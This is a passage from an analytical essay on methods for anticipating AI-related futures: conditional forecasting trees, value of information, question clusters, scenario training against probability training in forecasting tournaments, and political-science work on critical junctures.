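It would be a mistake for a planner to use these scores to decide where to act, because a question can be informative about a future that nobody can change. Knowing whether deep learning revenue will double every two years would help the superforecasters, but no one person or government decides whether it does. Of the 2030 questions from the interviews, the closest to a decision point is probably whether governments will build AI into the control of their nuclear weapons, or nuclear experts will worry about it. That question scored 0.68%, less than half the revenue question's score.

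Even when someone controls the event, the conditional probability may not show the effect of a choice. For example, the superforecasters thought extinction would be less likely, by a factor of 0.8 on average, if there were no aligned AGI by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took this condition as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that a government could make the world safer by cancelling alignment research.

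The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI depends on both the system's behavior and its developers' response. If it resolves yes, the forecasters become more worried, because they have learned that AI systems seek power. But the question resolves no if developers find such a system and leave it running, so a planner who treated the conditional forecast as advice would tell them not to shut it down.

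McCaslin and colleagues say that they didn't restrict their trees to causes or probe the experts for causal reasoning. That is fine for choosing signposts, which can be useful without causing the outcome, but it matters a great deal for choosing policies.

The two can differ completely. Suppose two rival countries might sign a treaty on AI, and relations between them are equally likely to be good or bad. If relations are good, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, and the countries sign 80% of the time. If relations are bad, the chance of a catastrophe is 25%, and they sign 20% of the time. The treaty itself has no effect on the chance of a catastrophe.

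| | Treaty signed | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Good relations | 5% | 5% |
| Bad relations | 25% | 25% |
| Forecaster who doesn't know the state of relations | 9% | 21% |

The forecaster's figures are correct. Eight of every ten treaties come from good relations and two from bad, which gives 9%. The treaty question would score 3.4% of the maximum, nearly as much as the second question in FRI's table, even though signing the treaty changes nothing.

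A score can also understate a decision's importance. Suppose a ministry repairs all of its bad dams and none of its sound ones. Repair cuts a bad dam's risk of failure from 40% to 10%, and a sound dam has a 10% risk without repair. Repaired and unrepaired dams then fail equally often, so knowing whether a dam was repaired doesn't help a forecaster predict its failure, and the question scores zero. Yet the repair is the most important decision the ministry makes. A planner who kept only high-scoring questions would remove it from the map.

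Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate figures for good and bad relations, as in the first two rows of the table, but this works only if they think of the right background condition. They can also imagine that a coin toss decides whether the countries sign, which breaks the link between the treaty and the countries' relations. Alexander's example of a conditional forecast is how a Democratic election win would "affect" the chance of a stock market crash, which is already a causal question. Giving the chance of a crash in years when Democrats win would not answer it.

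Experiments can show whether forecasters can predict effects, because the researchers decide who gets the treatment. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) uses 14,103 questions that AI models drew from the registered plans for 39 economics papers, without access to the results. Good scores would be encouraging, but the questions involve treatments that economists can study in a sample of people, and nobody can assign AI treaties at random.

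FRI treats the choice of policies as a separate step. In the cycle McCaslin and colleagues describe, forecasters first rate the informative questions, and then experts and forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost. The conditional-trees study covers only the earlier step. FRI now lists conditional forecasts about policies as part of its work.

### What an answer is worth to a minister

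Decision analysts use the term "value of information" differently, to mean how much better off someone can expect to be by learning an answer before they choose. Dai and colleagues trace this sense to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

Suppose a town has until June to decide whether to strengthen an old bridge. Strengthening it would cost 10 million and remove the danger. Engineers put the chance of a collapse at 23% if the town does nothing, and a collapse would cost 100 million. The town could find out one of two things before June. A new port nearby would bring heavy lorries and raise the risk to 55%. A laboratory test might show that the steel is in better condition than it looks, which would lower the risk to 5%.

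| | Will the port open? | Is the steel sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes | 20% | 10% |
| Risk of collapse if yes | 55% | 5% |
| Risk of collapse if no | 15% | 25% |
| Share of maximum information | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| Value to the town if the work costs 10 million | 0 | 0.5 million |
| Value to the town if the work costs 20 million | 4 million | 1.5 million |

On FRI's measure, the port question is almost five times as informative as the steel test. But strengthening the bridge costs 10 million, and even a 15% risk means an expected loss of 15 million, so the town should do the work whether or not the port opens. Only the steel test could change that decision. There is a one in ten chance that it would let the town skip the work and accept an expected loss of 5 million instead of paying 10 million, so the test is worth half a million on average.

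If the work costs 20 million, the port question becomes the more valuable one, because the town would do better to leave the bridge alone if the port doesn't open. The share of maximum information stays the same, since the formula doesn't include the cost of the work. Two towns with identical bridges and beliefs but different costs could therefore both be right to rank the questions in opposite orders.

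The two senses agree for somebody whose only decision is which probability to announce, and whose reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. For that person, FRI's score is exactly what an answer is worth. This describes a forecaster in a tournament fairly well, but not a minister. McCaslin and colleagues write that intermediate events are relevant to policy in proportion to how strongly they are linked to the outcome and how likely they are. The bridge is a counterexample, because the port is more likely and more informative overall than the good test result, yet the town can ignore it.

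Timing also affects the two measures differently. A steel test in July is no use to the town, but a forecaster learns as much from it as from one in May. For the worried experts in FRI's study, questions about 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum informativeness, against 0.63% for questions about 2030. If they're right, the best evidence about extinction from AI will arrive after most of the decisions it could inform.

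To find how much a decision point itself matters, a planner has to compare the expected result of the best choice with what will happen by default. Neither measure makes this comparison. In the dam example at the start, a ministry that would otherwise wait gains 5 million by repairing. A useful ranking of decision points would start with this gain, and planners could then use the value of information to decide what to investigate before the deadline. Both calculations need estimates of what a choice would cause, and for AI these will often be guesses.

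### Question clusters

In 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. For each long-term scenario, analysts write a *question cluster*, a set of precise, short-term questions whose answers would help show whether that scenario is unfolding. They choose questions that are each informative but differ from one another, so that the set covers as much as possible. For scenarios in which China triumphs or implodes, a cluster might include questions about next year's growth rate, the number of clashes at sea and whether a large bank fails.

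Forecasters then assign probabilities to the questions. Clusters can give earlier warning than a plain list of signposts because the probabilities can change before anything on the list has happened. If a bank failure would be a sign of implosion, a rise in its probability from 5% to 20% is an earlier sign. A government that takes a year to respond may need that extra time. The questions also resolve soon enough to show how accurate the forecasters are.

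Choosing questions that differ is hard because people have to judge how the questions overlap. FRI tried this with four of its best questions and seven superforecasters. Each forecaster gave a probability for all 16 yes-or-no combinations, and a chance of extinction under each one. If both the pathogen event and the million deaths occurred, the group would raise its estimate of extinction risk from 0.94% to 6.21%. If all four events occurred, its estimate would be 10.7 times as high as now, and if none did, about a third as high. The exercise was demanding even with four questions, and FRI didn't ask the experts to do it. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, so in practice the makers of a cluster have to judge most of the overlap informally.

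### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turned the idea into a procedure in 2026, in a joint paper from RAND and Metaculus. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* brings together project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results. It has five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the aims, the period and who has a stake in the result.
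2. Write scenarios, break them down into driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into forecasting questions. Keep the questions with a high value of information.
3. Arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driving force.
4. Feed the forecasts and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and think again when an answer is surprising or contradicts an important assumption.
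5. Brief officials on the results, and repeat the process in time with their planning cycle.

The second step resembles the scoring of driving forces in the four-box method. A question has a high value of information only if it is important and uncertain, because people learn little when an almost certain event happens. The numbers make the planners' judgement explicit, so a colleague can challenge it.

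The problem of the dams also applies to the filter. A question about what the officials will do may score low, either because forecasters already expect a certain choice or because the choice is hard to separate from its causes. A simple remedy would be to use the first step to list the decisions the officials face, with the latest useful date for each, and to keep a question about every decision regardless of its score. This rule would keep the steel test, but it would keep the port question only if the work were expensive.

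An agency that finds five steps too many could follow Stebbins and colleagues and simply add forecasts to the methods it already uses.

No published trial seems to compare Integrated Strategic Forecasting with scenarios or forecasts alone. One demonstration used Metaculus's AI to map how the AI landscape would change once companies had released AI agents as desktop products. A trial would have to follow officials who use the procedure and officials who don't for several years, and check which group noticed important changes in time to act.

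RAND has since closed the forecasting programme that produced the method. Several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public had submitted forecasts to it. The site is now a read-only archive, so anyone who wants to test the procedure will need forecasts from elsewhere, perhaps from Metaculus or AI systems.

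## Do scenarios or probabilities lead to better judgement?

Researchers have rarely compared scenario planning and probability forecasting as whole procedures, but they have run experiments on parts of both. Many of these experiments score the *accuracy* of people's forecasts, others measure *breadth*, meaning how many different futures a person takes seriously, and only a few test whether people make better *decisions*. Scenario planners mostly promise breadth and good decisions, while forecasters mostly measure accuracy. A single experiment can therefore count against scenarios on one measure and in their favor on another.

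### Tetlock's Canada exercise

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, includes a test of whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. He had placed his experts on a scale from *hedgehogs*, who explain most events with one big idea, to *foxes*, who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes forecast better, and after a wrong forecast they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount required by probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. A scenario exercise ought to make hedgehogs think more like foxes.

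Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, Tetlock first asked experts how likely Canada was to break up or stay together, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the question into detailed futures in which separatists won or lost elections and the referendum, the economy did well or badly, and the two sides were more or less hostile. The experts gave each future a probability. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that these probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

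In a made-up example of how that can happen, an expert puts the chance that Canada breaks up at 20% and the chance that it stays together at 80%. Asked to imagine four ways the country could break up, the expert finds each one fairly believable and gives it 15%. The chance of a break-up is now 60%, and the expert still gives 80% to Canada staying together, for a total of 140%. Scaling the figures back to 100% puts the chance of a break-up at about 43%, more than double the first estimate, though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

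Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a future led people to assign it a higher probability, and this effect was larger for experts than for well-informed amateurs, for foxes than for hedgehogs, and for futures that involved change. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2006) that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst of all.

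When Tetlock showed the experts that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, the hedgehogs mostly returned to their original forecasts. The foxes corrected the totals but still rated change as more likely than they had at first, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

LeCompte rightly calls the evidence about accuracy limited. It covers only a couple of topics, and an exercise that makes people expect change will look bad whenever nothing changes. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by little more than one percentage point. If the vote had gone the other way, the foxes' corrected forecasts might have looked accurate. But the 209% would still have been wrong, and Tetlock found that experts overestimate the chance of change even without scenarios.

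Tetlock's result is worrying for AI scenarios, since his experts were most wrong about enormous change in their own specialties. Most AI scenarios describe enormous change, and specialists write many of them.

Scenarios did help with a different error, the tendency to remember old forecasts as better than they were. Exercises that took experts back to the conditions of the time partly corrected those memories. But when experts imagined how history might have gone differently, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, with foxes' totals the highest. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts committed to a theory of history, as hedgehogs are, were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out otherwise. So anyone who asks experts to list past near misses will probably get too many from foxes and too few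 from hedgehogs.

### Training in scenarios against training in probability

The best comparison of the two approaches comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the first two years. In the first, from September 2011 to April 2012, the project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but able to see how others had forecast, or in teams of up to 25.

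Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

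Both trained groups beat the untrained group, and probability training beat scenario training (p = .026). Mellers and colleagues used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. The table averages the groups' first-year scores over the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

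| Training | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenarios | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mostly in the first week, when forecasters knew least. By the middle of a question it made almost no difference, while the benefit of probability training lasted. This may be because scenario training mainly helps people think of possibilities at the start, but the differences are small and Mellers and colleagues did not test that explanation.

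A second analysis of the same year, however, found no difference in accuracy between people given scenario training and people given probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) looked only at people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11% and probability training by 10%.

The two results are compatible. Chang and colleagues had 113 people with scenario training and 119 with probability training, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either method. Their comparison also left out people who could see others' forecasts or who worked in teams. In the scores that Mellers and colleagues report, probability training had a larger lead over scenario training among those people. One possible reason is that probability training taught people to average estimates, which is most useful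 when they have others' estimates to work with.

Scenario training improved accuracy, whereas Tetlock's scenario exercise had reduced it. The difference is probably that the trainers warned people not to overpredict change or give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which were the main errors in the Canada exercise. The tournament therefore tested 45 minutes of careful advice about scenarios, not the months of group work that scenario planning involves at Shell or the Centre for Future Generations.

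The project tested scenario training and probability training separately for only one year. It then combined them into a single module, which improved scores by 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the principles they had used in each forecast. Those who said they had used comparison classes, meaning the record of similar past events, were clearly more accurate. "Wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to scenario thinking, made no detectable difference. These were the forecasters' own reports, and people may find comparison classes easier to use on questions that are easy anyway.

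Good forecasting habits also failed to help with one surprise. In September 2011 the forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them began at about 20%, roughly how often such a death occurs in a four-month period, and lowered the figure as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their approach was reasonable and worked well over many questions, but planners should not expect accurate forecasters to warn them of every rare turning point.

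### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Many officials avoid giving numerical probabilities. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy said that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe this case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, which examines how much accuracy people lose by being vague.

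One study took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project had made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. It rounded each forecast as if the forecaster had used words instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. For example, intelligence analysts often express low, moderate or high confidence, which divides the scale into three. Any forecast above 67% then becomes 83.3%, the middle of the top third. A bare "we assess" means that something is more likely than not, which divides the scale in two.

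The table shows the average increase in error. "Official terms" are the seven phrases that the Director of National Intelligence recommends, such as "even chance" for 45% to 55%.

| Forecasters | Official terms | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
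| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their forecasts were so accurate. A 98% forecast of an event that happens has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding it to 83.3% raises the error to 0.028, about 70 times as large, though both forecasts were good. A few such questions pull up the average, and the median increase for superforecasters with two steps was 142%.

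Friedman and colleagues conclude that vagueness consistently reduces accuracy, and the table supports them. For most people, however, using the official terms reduced accuracy by less than 1%, much less than an hour of training improved it. The exact percentage therefore seems to matter less than having a vocabulary with fairly narrow, agreed ranges. Using words probably reduces accuracy more than the study suggests, because the researchers assumed that everybody would read a phrase as the middle of its range, and Kennedy did not.

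The study also weakens the claim that only mathematically minded people can use fine distinctions between probabilities. Once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill, education and numeracy did not predict who lost the most accuracy from rounding. People who had received probability training or worked in groups lost more, so their finer distinctions were informative.

Scenario sets without likelihoods are vaguer than anything in the table. If a planner refuses to say which answer to a yes-or-no question is more likely, that is much the same as always saying 50%, which gives an error score of 0.25. The forecasters in the study averaged 0.153, so the planner's error would be about 63% higher. This is a fair criticism of scenarios only when the planner needs to know how likely something is and the question resembles those in the tournament.

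### What scenarios do to managers and planners

In experiments reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked people to give ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with scenarios. The ranges generally became wider. This was probably an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow, though ranges can also be too wide.

Scenario planning reduced the effect of *framing* in an experiment with management students by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). Framing affects people's choices when they decide differently because the same facts are described in another way. For example, a manager may approve a project described as having an 80% chance of success but reject it when it is described as having a 20% chance of failure.

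Tests on working professionals are more useful here than tests on students, who have no professional experience to unlearn. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, reports field experiments with freight transport planners. Working through several scenarios did not consistently raise or lower the experts' confidence in their judgements. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell according to how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered. They also came to prefer more flexible investments.

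Of these experiments, this one involves choices most like those on a map of decision points. Flexible options are often right when the future is uncertain, as the sea-wall example showed. But flexibility usually means giving something up, and the experiment could not show whether the planners chose better, because nobody knows yet how the freight network will develop or whether those investments will succeed.

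Opinions followed the latest scenario, which is also a reason for caution. Officials may like a policy more if they assess it just after an exercise about a rogue AI than just after one about a stock market crash.

### When a worse forecast leads to a better choice

A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a hospital keeps its emergency generators in the basement. The chance of a serious flood in the next ten years is 5%, and a flood would cost 100 million. Moving the generators upstairs would cost 2 million and prevent the damage.

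The hospital's manager has never thought about floods, so in effect puts the chance of one at zero. After a vivid scenario exercise, the manager puts it at 30%. This forecast is less accurate, and its expected Brier score worsens from 0.05 to 0.11. But the manager now moves the generators, which saves the hospital 3 million on average.

If the only remedy is a flood wall that costs 10 million, the same manager will build it, because 30% of 100 million is 30 million. The wall is worth only 5 million, so the exercise has led the hospital to waste 5 million.

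Scenario exercises can help governments preparing for advanced AI find cheap precautions, but they are a bad way to justify expensive ones. Training a few officials to test models is cheap, so a scenario that exaggerates the danger does little harm if it leads to that training. Halting the development of large models would be very expensive, and inflated probabilities like those from the Canada exercise could do real damage if governments relied on them to make that decision.

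The experiments suggest that a team can keep the benefits of scenarios by first writing down its probability for the broad outcome. It can then use the scenarios to look for things it has missed, and raise its probability only if somebody can name a new reason to. In the experiment on British intelligence analysts, rescaling probabilities that didn't add up to 100% made them more accurate. In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes were still less accurate after the same correction than they had been before they started. This may be because the scenarios had already influenced their judgement in ways that rescaling could not undo.

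The evidence that probability training improves accuracy is strong, since it comes from randomised comparisons with hundreds of people a year over several years. The evidence that scenarios make people consider more possibilities is weaker but fairly consistent, and Tetlock's experts show how much this can reduce accuracy. There is no good evidence that either method leads to better decisions. Accurate forecasts should help someone choosing between known options, but nobody had to act on the forecasts made in the tournaments.

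### From three months to twenty-five years

Most of this evidence concerns the near future. The questions in the first two tournaments stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. They found that precision helped across the time horizons in their data, but they say the data cannot show whether it helps with forecasts over several years.

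Even within that range, accuracy fell quickly as the forecast horizon grew. Superforecasters had an error score of 0.07 in the last week of a question and 0.25 in the first. Untrained people working alone scored about 0.45 in the first week, hardly better than always answering 50%. If errors grow this much over a few months, we can't assume that skill on such questions extends to forecasts about 2035.

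There is a little direct evidence about long horizons. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years that Tetlock collected from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage over the shorter periods.

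Planners can apply the second finding now by checking whether AI specialists beat informed outsiders on questions that resolve next year. If they don't, there is little reason to trust them more about the next decade. The experiment mentioned at the beginning isn't encouraging, since AI experts and skilled generalists both underestimated progress on benchmarks, though the experts improved faster.

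The long-range results are also fragile. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated them as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Only a handful of countries change in 25 years, so a single event that nearly happened can determine which forecasters look accurate.

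They also chose these subjects because they change slowly. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, so a forecaster who says "probably not" will usually be right. AI has been changing fast, and the same habit would have failed badly on many AI questions in recent years. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's better short-term forecasters were also better over longer periods. That is a reason to ask people with good forecasting records about AI, but Tetlock's questions were also about politics and economics.

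Some parts of the training should carry over to questions about 2040. Probabilities still have to add up to 100%, and people are presumably at least as overconfident about distant events as about near ones. Estimating from past cases, the technique most closely linked to accuracy, will probably carry over worst. A forecaster can count how often ruling parties lose elections, but there are no past cases of AGI to count. People have suggested the industrial revolution, the atomic bomb and the internet as comparisons, and a forecaster's answer will depend heavily on which they choose.

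Tournament forecasters could also learn from their scores within months, but someone who forecasts the state of AI in 2040 must wait until then. The tournament results are therefore most useful for short-term questions in clusters like the ones Scoblic and Tetlock propose. Experiments show that trained people can put useful numbers on such questions, but not that correct answers to the right ones add up to a good picture of the next fifteen years.

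## What makes a branch point one that mattered?

Two careful judges could draw up very different reference lists for the same map. Political scientists have been arguing about a similar problem since 1967, when Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to three "crucial junctures" in each country's history. Most writers now use the term *critical juncture* for a short period in which constraints loosen and choices can have long-lasting effects.

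### Loosened constraints

Scholars used the phrase "critical juncture" rather casually for decades before Capoccia and Kelemen tried to define it precisely in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). They define it as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". In ordinary times the economy, existing organisations and people's habits of thought leave politicians little room to choose. During a juncture these influences weaken, so powerful people have more options and their choices have heavier consequences. The choice then starts a self-reinforcing process, and the room for choice shrinks again.

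One example is Germany in January 1933, the month before Hitler became chancellor. In the historian Henry Ashby Turner's account, about a dozen people mattered. Turner thinks a return to full democracy was already out of reach, but a military government was still possible. The army could have kept order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. Turner concluded from the documents that these men were free to follow their own preferences. If they had only been carrying out the wishes of powerful interests behind the scenes, the month would have been much less critical, because a different dozen men would have done the same.

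"Short" means short compared with what follows. A decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. Absolute length also matters, because the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that old or new constraints will limit people's choices.

A juncture is also critical for something in particular. A crisis can transform a country's party system without changing its courts, and an institution can reach a critical juncture while the rest of the country is calm. Anyone judging whether a certain month was a turning point therefore has to say for what.

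Capoccia and Kelemen insist on the role of power because political scientists borrowed much of this thinking from economics, where the typical example has no central decision-maker. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island that gets its first cars all at once. Drivers pick a side of the road more or less at random until one side gets ahead, and then everybody joins it. In much of Europe, however, governments chose the side. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across the continent. A map of decision points needs cases like Napoleon's, where there is a decision-maker to advise, because nobody can advise thousands of drivers who are each reacting to the others.

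### Grading a juncture

Historians often disagree about which of two moments was the more important. Capoccia and Kelemen propose grading each moment on two quantities. The *probability jump* is how much the juncture raised the chance of the outcome and how close to certain it left it. The *temporal leverage* compares the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome with the length of the juncture itself. They suggest combining the two like this:

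criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. The logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highest on age alone. A negative score means the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome.

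The table applies the formula to four invented cases. The probabilities in the first two rows come from an example by Capoccia and Kelemen.

| Case | Lowest chance of the outcome | Chance afterwards | Length of the juncture | Time to the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks held years ahead | 10% | 60% | 1 month | 5 years | 1.4 |
| A last-minute meeting | 90% | 95% | 1 hour | 6 hours | 0.1 |
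| A slow drift | 10% | 60% | 10 years | 5 years | −0.2 |
| A crisis that the old order survives | 40% | 95% | 1 month | 5 years | 2.1 |

The last-minute meeting settled very little, though it may have been the most dramatic event. The slow drift raised the probability as much as the talks did, but it does not qualify as a branch point that mattered because it lasted longer than the wait for the outcome.

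Capoccia and Kelemen apply the same reasoning to the European Union, whose treaties gradually became something like a constitution. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides national law. These rulings may not have been the turning point they appear to be, even though the later system depended on them. The court had a standing interest in extending its own power and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have made the rulings later if it had not made them then. National courts and governments also took until 1979 to accept them fully, so the juncture lasted sixteen years.

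Capoccia and Kelemen rate Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome much higher. The article lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European court. A low-level German customs official suggested it during the negotiations, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee the article's effects. It gave the court its flow of cases and gave national judges and litigants reasons to keep sending more.

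A judge can ask whether somebody would have made the original choice a year or two later if the people involved had chosen differently. If so, the event probably belongs lower on the list, however famous it is.

Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thought. They sensibly do not expect historians to calculate scores, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to the past. The formula has three weaknesses as a guide to compiling a reference list.

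It treats time inconsistently. T₁ is the wait for the outcome, but the German example compares the one-month juncture with the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted, which gives a logarithm of 5.0. If the outcome is a consolidated dictatorship, it had arrived by August 1934, when Hitler also took over the presidency. That makes the wait eighteen months and the logarithm 2.9. The length of the legacy seems the better measure of importance, but it isn't yet known for recent events. A month-long decision that ended a year ago can have a logarithm of at most 2.5 so far.

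The formula also has no term for choice, although the definition depends on choice. If an eruption destroys a town and the survivors never go back, the eruption can score as highly as a government's decision to move them.

Finally, the probability jump gives low scores to bad decisions that everybody expected. If forecasters thought the dam ministry equally likely to wait or repair, a decision to wait raises the risk of failure by 15 points, from 20% to 35%. If they thought it 90% likely to wait, the same decision raises the risk by only 3 points, from 32%. In both cases, repair would have left the risk 30 points lower than waiting. The probability jump is useful to an observer who wants to know how much the decision changed a well-informed forecast, but the minister's adviser needs the 30-point difference between the options.

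### Slow change

Capoccia and Kelemen warn against confusing a critical juncture with a *tipping point*, where a slowly building cause passes a threshold and the outcome suddenly changes. For example, a small language might lose speakers for sixty years, as fewer parents teach it to their children each year, until the last school that uses it closes in a single week. Somebody might have prevented the closure, but the chance that the language would die had been rising steadily, so nobody had unusual power over its future that week.

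Similarly, the cost of training a dangerous AI model may fall steadily until a small group can afford to train one. That day would be a tipping point and a useful signpost to mark on a map. The decision points come earlier, when somebody could slow the fall in cost or prepare for its effects.

Critics of this approach, most prominently Kathleen Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck, argue that much important change is gradual and that small adjustments can add up to a transformation. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that transformations can happen this way, and recommend a different model for such cases.

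The two patterns can also mix. Barzachka argues that neither a sudden outside shock nor most accounts of gradual change fully explain why Britain left the European Union. Barzachka calls Brexit a *hybrid critical juncture*, a period of unusual openness that built up gradually from outside causes, inside causes and people's choices. Since a slow build-up can lead to a real juncture, a judge should ask whether the choice was still open at the end, and should not strike an event off the list just because pressure had been rising for years.

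### Near misses

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that critical junctures need not end in change, although many scholars define them as moments of change. If several outcomes were possible, one of them was a return to the old arrangement, and the period still counts as a juncture if that is what happened. They call these cases *near misses*.

Leaving them out distorts what a historian learns. Suppose twenty democracies go through a severe crisis, and ten collapse. A historian who studies only those ten finds that nine had banned an extremist party, and concludes that bans are dangerous. But if nine of the ten survivors had also banned one, the bans don't explain why some democracies collapsed and others survived. Studying only cases with a certain result is called *selecting on the outcome*. Capoccia's earlier research on interwar Europe avoids it by including democracies where leaders' decisions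 helped prevent a breakdown.

The formula counts near misses because it measures change from the lowest probability *during* the juncture. Suppose, as in the last row of the table, that the old order had a 90% chance of surviving before the crisis, 40% at the worst moment and 95% afterwards. The change from before to after is 5 points, but the change from the worst moment is 55 points, and the crisis has the highest score of the four.

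Near misses also occur in ordinary politics. Some American presidents take office when the dominant political coalition is weak and they could build a new one. Curt Nicholls and Adam Myers found that some of these presidents fail to do so, and that the shift to a new coalition may then take much longer.

Near misses are the hardest entries for a judge of AI maps to get right. A law that a governor nearly signed leaves a record, but a company's decision not to release a model may leave none outside the company. Judges with different temperaments, such as Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs, would also disagree about which near misses to include.

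### Rules for imagining what did not happen

Anyone who calls something a near miss, or says that a choice mattered, is claiming that history could have gone differently. Writers on counterfactuals have developed rules to keep such claims from becoming fiction, and Capoccia and Kelemen adopt two of them.

The first is *theoretical consistency*. In James Mahoney's version, the alternative must have been available during the juncture, and theory must suggest that the actors should have adopted it. This rule favours cases where the actual choice was surprising.

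The second is *historical consistency*, or the minimal-rewrite rule, which requires the historian to change as little of the past as possible. A good way to do this is to consider only available options that the people involved discussed and narrowly rejected. The rule also excludes claims about effects so distant that other things would surely have changed in the meantime.

Turner's account of Germany shows how much this narrows the range of what-if questions. "What if the generals had set up a military government in January 1933?" passes, because the option was under consideration and the army was strong enough to carry it out. "What if Germany had returned to full democracy that month?" fails if Turner is right that this was no longer possible. "What would a military government have done to Europe by 1960?" also fails, because far too much else could have happened in 27 years.

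In practice a historian reconstructs the decision step by step. In a later handbook chapter, Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, lists what to establish from the sources:

- who the key decision-makers were
- which choices were really available to them, and not just imaginable
- how close they came to choosing something else
- what the other choice would probably have led to

There may be as much evidence about a rejected option as about the chosen one, since minutes and letters record both. The last item is the weakest because documents alone can't establish it. A historian can sometimes support it by finding a similar country that chose the other option, but a country that faces the same crisis later may have learned from the first, so the two cases are not fully independent.

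The rules reduce the number of claims a judge can make, but requiring that an option was "considered and narrowly rejected" excludes options that nobody thought of. If a government in 2024 never discussed a cheap precaution that would have prevented a disaster in 2026, the minimal-rewrite rule excludes that precaution, even though a good map should have included it. A reference list probably needs a separate place for options that were available but that nobody considered, with a higher standard of proof that they were practical.

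### Critical events

Laura García-Montoya and Mahoney later developed a stricter account in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), which defines a *critical event* as one that is both contingent and causally important for a particular outcome.

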